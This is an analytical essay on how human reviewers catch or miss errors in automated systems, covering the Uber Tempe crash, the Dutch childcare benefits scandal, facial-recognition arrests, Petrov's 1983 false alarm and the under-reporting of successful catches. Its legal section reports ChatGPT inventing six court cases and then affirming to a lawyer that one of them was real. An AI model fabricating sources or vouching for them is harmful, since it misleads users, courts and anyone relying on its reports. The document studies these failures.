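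The NTSB found that Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, so the task was possible for someone who was watching. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to do much.

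While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console instead of at the road, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

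The NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible after 73 trips on the same route, but one person's behaviour can't establish it. She began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not gradually lose concentration during that drive. The board showed more clearly that Uber had made such behaviour easier to get away with. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars but removed the colleague who might have spotted Herzberg or objected to the phone.

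Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Managers should have seen from those cases that the operators were an unreliable safeguard.

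The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's findings are meant to prevent accidents and do not assign legal blame.

The criminal case dealt only with the operator. Polk (2019), a county attorney from outside the area, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found no basis for charging the company but did not explain why in her letter. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation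 for three years. At the hearing, NHPR reported, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, without help from the operator.

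### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case resembles our benefits office. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials then investigated the parents the model selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses official documents to describe how this worked.

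The officials were supposed to check whether an application was actually wrong, but they could not see what information had produced its score. Having a nationality other than Dutch raised the score. A caseworker who knew that a file had been flagged for this reason might have discounted the score. Instead, they could only search the file for something that might justify the suspicion. More time for each file would not have shown them why it was flagged.

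A search like that will often find something, because parents forget signatures or pay a contribution late. The authority treated such minor mistakes as fraud and demanded large sums back at once. For years the authority and the courts also read the law to mean that a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. An official who thought this unfair had little power to decide otherwise.

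The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, and money taken from honest parents counted toward that total as much as money taken from fraudsters. It suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected, so a family could lose its income before an official had found any mistake. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so officials missed corrections that better-informed parents could have offered.

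Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages ended. The model was only partly responsible. Amnesty International's full report calls it a small but important part of the scandal and also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings. The press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), comes close to blaming the model for everything.

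Tests of how often reviewers correct a model can miss harm caused by the rule applied after the review. If the model flags an application as inaccurate and the caseworker finds a missing signature, both are right. The test would record no error, although the rule applied next could ruin the family. Better reviewers can't prevent that harm unless they are allowed to depart from the rule.

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021 and promised victims a fixed sum in compensation. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using data on nationality. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

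### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police forces that use facial recognition commonly tell detectives that a match is only a lead. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most similar, even if none of them is the suspect. A detective is supposed to find other evidence before making an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photograph. The document reporting the match carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and was not grounds for an arrest.

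The police then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor, who picked him out. But she had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in that video, so anyone comparing the two was likely to notice the resemblance as well. The line-up appeared to confirm the match but added almost no independent evidence.

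The detectives had enough time to investigate, since the theft had taken place in October 2018, some 15 months before the arrest. They also had the power to look for a witness from the shop or ask Williams where he had been. They held him for about 30 hours. Detroit's police chief blamed poor detective work, and no officer faced criminal charges. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to make arrests based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

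The second part of that agreement is more useful because it stops the police from counting a line-up as independent evidence when the match alone put the person in it. The chief had said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if detectives relied on it alone. By that rough estimate, only four of every 100 leads would be right. If detectives wrongly confirmed just 5 per cent of the other 96, they would arrest about five innocent people for every four guilty ones, even if they missed none of the guilty.

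Williams's arrest was one of several like it. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after facial-recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It identified at least eight people who had been wrongfully arrested. In most of those cases, the police had not checked the person's alibi. A rule that a match is "a lead only" evidently needs someone to enforce it, such as a prosecutor who refuses to seek a warrant until the file contains evidence from another source.

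### Invented cases in court filings

When lawyers use a chatbot for research, made-up cases are an unusually easy error to check for, because a legal database can usually show within minutes whether a cited case exists.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a filing, and it produced six cases that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing in March 2023 without checking the cases. Under US federal court rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments have a proper basis after reasonable inquiry, so LoDuca had a duty to check the filing and the authority to remove anything he could not verify.

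Schwartz tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, which had invented it, whether it was real. ChatGPT answered that it was. The airline's lawyers then told the court that they could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered the two men to supply copies. They submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them. He said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool.

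In that case the opposing lawyers and the judge caught what the first two reviewers had missed. But in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed a binding order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, as the winning side often does in American courts. The judge could have checked the draft and had the authority to reject it.

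The wife pointed them out on appeal. The husband's lawyer replied with a brief containing 15 citations, 11 of which the appeal court called "bogus". In June 2025 the court cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected that AI had produced the citations but could not confirm it. They did not penalise the trial judge. Later that year, two US federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders, which the judges had since withdrawn.

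Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It listed more than 500 cases by the end of 2025, and he was adding several a day, so the total is now likely to be much higher. Many involve people who represented themselves and had no lawyer to check the filing. The problem extends to academic papers. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted by two leading computing conferences in 2025, all of them approved by expert reviewers, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

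These failures are hard to blame on a lack of information or authority. A busy reader has little reason to look up a convincing citation, and may assume that an earlier reader has done so. Courts could reduce the problem by using a program to look up every citation in a legal database. This would catch invented cases, but a person would still have to check whether the real ones support the argument.

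### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for the failure of a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. In her account, this protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

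The idea makes two claims that are worth testing separately: that the nearest person takes the blame, and that this person had little control.

The Tempe crash fits the first claim well. Vasquez was the only person convicted, while Uber, which had removed the second operator and the automatic braking, faced no criminal charge. The crash fits the second claim only in part. Vasquez did not design the one-second delay or decide to work alone, but she could have watched the road, and the safety board thought that would probably have been enough. If she had been staring ahead after hours of uneventful driving and had noticed Herzberg a second too late, prosecuting her would have been a much clearer example of a crumple zone, because people watching for rare events do lapse in this way.

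In the Netherlands, the cabinet took the blame and resigned, and the officials who handled the files did not become the public face of the scandal. The system's failures harmed the parents, whom the authority labelled as fraudsters while refusing to tell them why. The parents had even less control than an operator would, but calling them a crumple zone would stretch Elish's term, because they were the subjects of the decisions, not the reviewers.

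Detroit's police chief blamed his detectives and defended the technology, as her account would predict. But the detectives had a written warning, months to investigate and the power to drop the lead, so the blame was mostly fair. The city paid the damages. The lawyers in *Mata* also had ample control. In the Georgia case, the trial judge was nearest to the final decision and had full authority, but the lawyer received the penalty.

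So the moral crumple zone partly fits one of the four cases and fits the others poorly. The cases were chosen for their prominence, so they can't show how common it is, and organisations may find it easiest to blame an operator when no outsider investigates the accident. The idea is still a good reason to ask what a reviewer could have done before deciding what they deserve. Vasquez and Uber could both be held responsible, and punishing Vasquez did not make later cars any more likely to brake.

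### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported it as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

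Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The warning system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, although any missiles might still have been out of range. He also knew the system as an engineer and understood how it could fail. He had very little time, but he had the authority to say that the system was wrong.

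Most accounts of that night rely heavily on Petrov's own memory. He said he was never sure the warning was false, and put the odds at about even. He also could not have launched a missile himself. Officers above him would have had to accept the warning and order a response, and they might have rejected it too. It is therefore not certain that he prevented a nuclear war, but he did stop a serious error that it was his job to catch.

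His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly during the alarm. He received no reward. The incident, one of the most important cases of a person correcting a machine, stayed secret until the 1990s, whereas a failure that night would almost certainly have become public.

### Why successful catches are seldom reported

Less dramatic catches usually leave no public record. For example, an operator who brakes for a pedestrian then drives on, and a lawyer who finds an invented case deletes it. Accident reports are therefore almost entirely about errors that reviewers missed, and only those that did visible harm.

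Suppose investigators know of ten crashes in which a test-car operator failed to step in. If the cars got into 20 dangerous situations in total, the operators dealt with half of them, but if there were 10,000, they dealt with 99.9 per cent. The ten crash reports could be identical in both cases, so reading them more closely would not reveal which was true.

Uber could have estimated how many dangers its operators caught. When an operator took over, the car's tablet displayed a button for marking the situation as critical, and Uber could have counted those reports and checked them against the recordings. But according to the NTSB, Uber recorded its camera checks of operators only when they found a violation, so those records, like a collection of accident reports, left out the cases where nothing went wrong. Uber could say that it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, but not how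 many checks it had made.

An organisation's records can mislead in the opposite direction because, like a log of overrides, they often contain only the errors that someone caught. The model in *Flow-by-Flow* implies that such records can look better when review gets worse. Suppose our benefits office handles 1,000 claims and the system is wrong on 100 of them. If caseworkers detect 80 per cent of the errors, the office records 80 and misses 20. If they become overloaded and detect only 40 per cent, it records 40 and misses 60, and a manager who looked only at the recorded errors would think the system was making half as many.

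Charlotin's database has the same limitation. It includes only fabrications that a court eventually noticed, and the total can rise because lawyers are submitting more of them or because judges and opponents have started looking for them. It leaves out those that went unnoticed and those that a careful colleague removed before filing. The eight known wrongful arrests are also a minimum, since a suspect may never learn that facial recognition was used.

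Aviation has tried to learn from errors that people caught in time. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report incidents and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs. These reports have revealed many hazards before they killed anyone. But reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how often such events happen.
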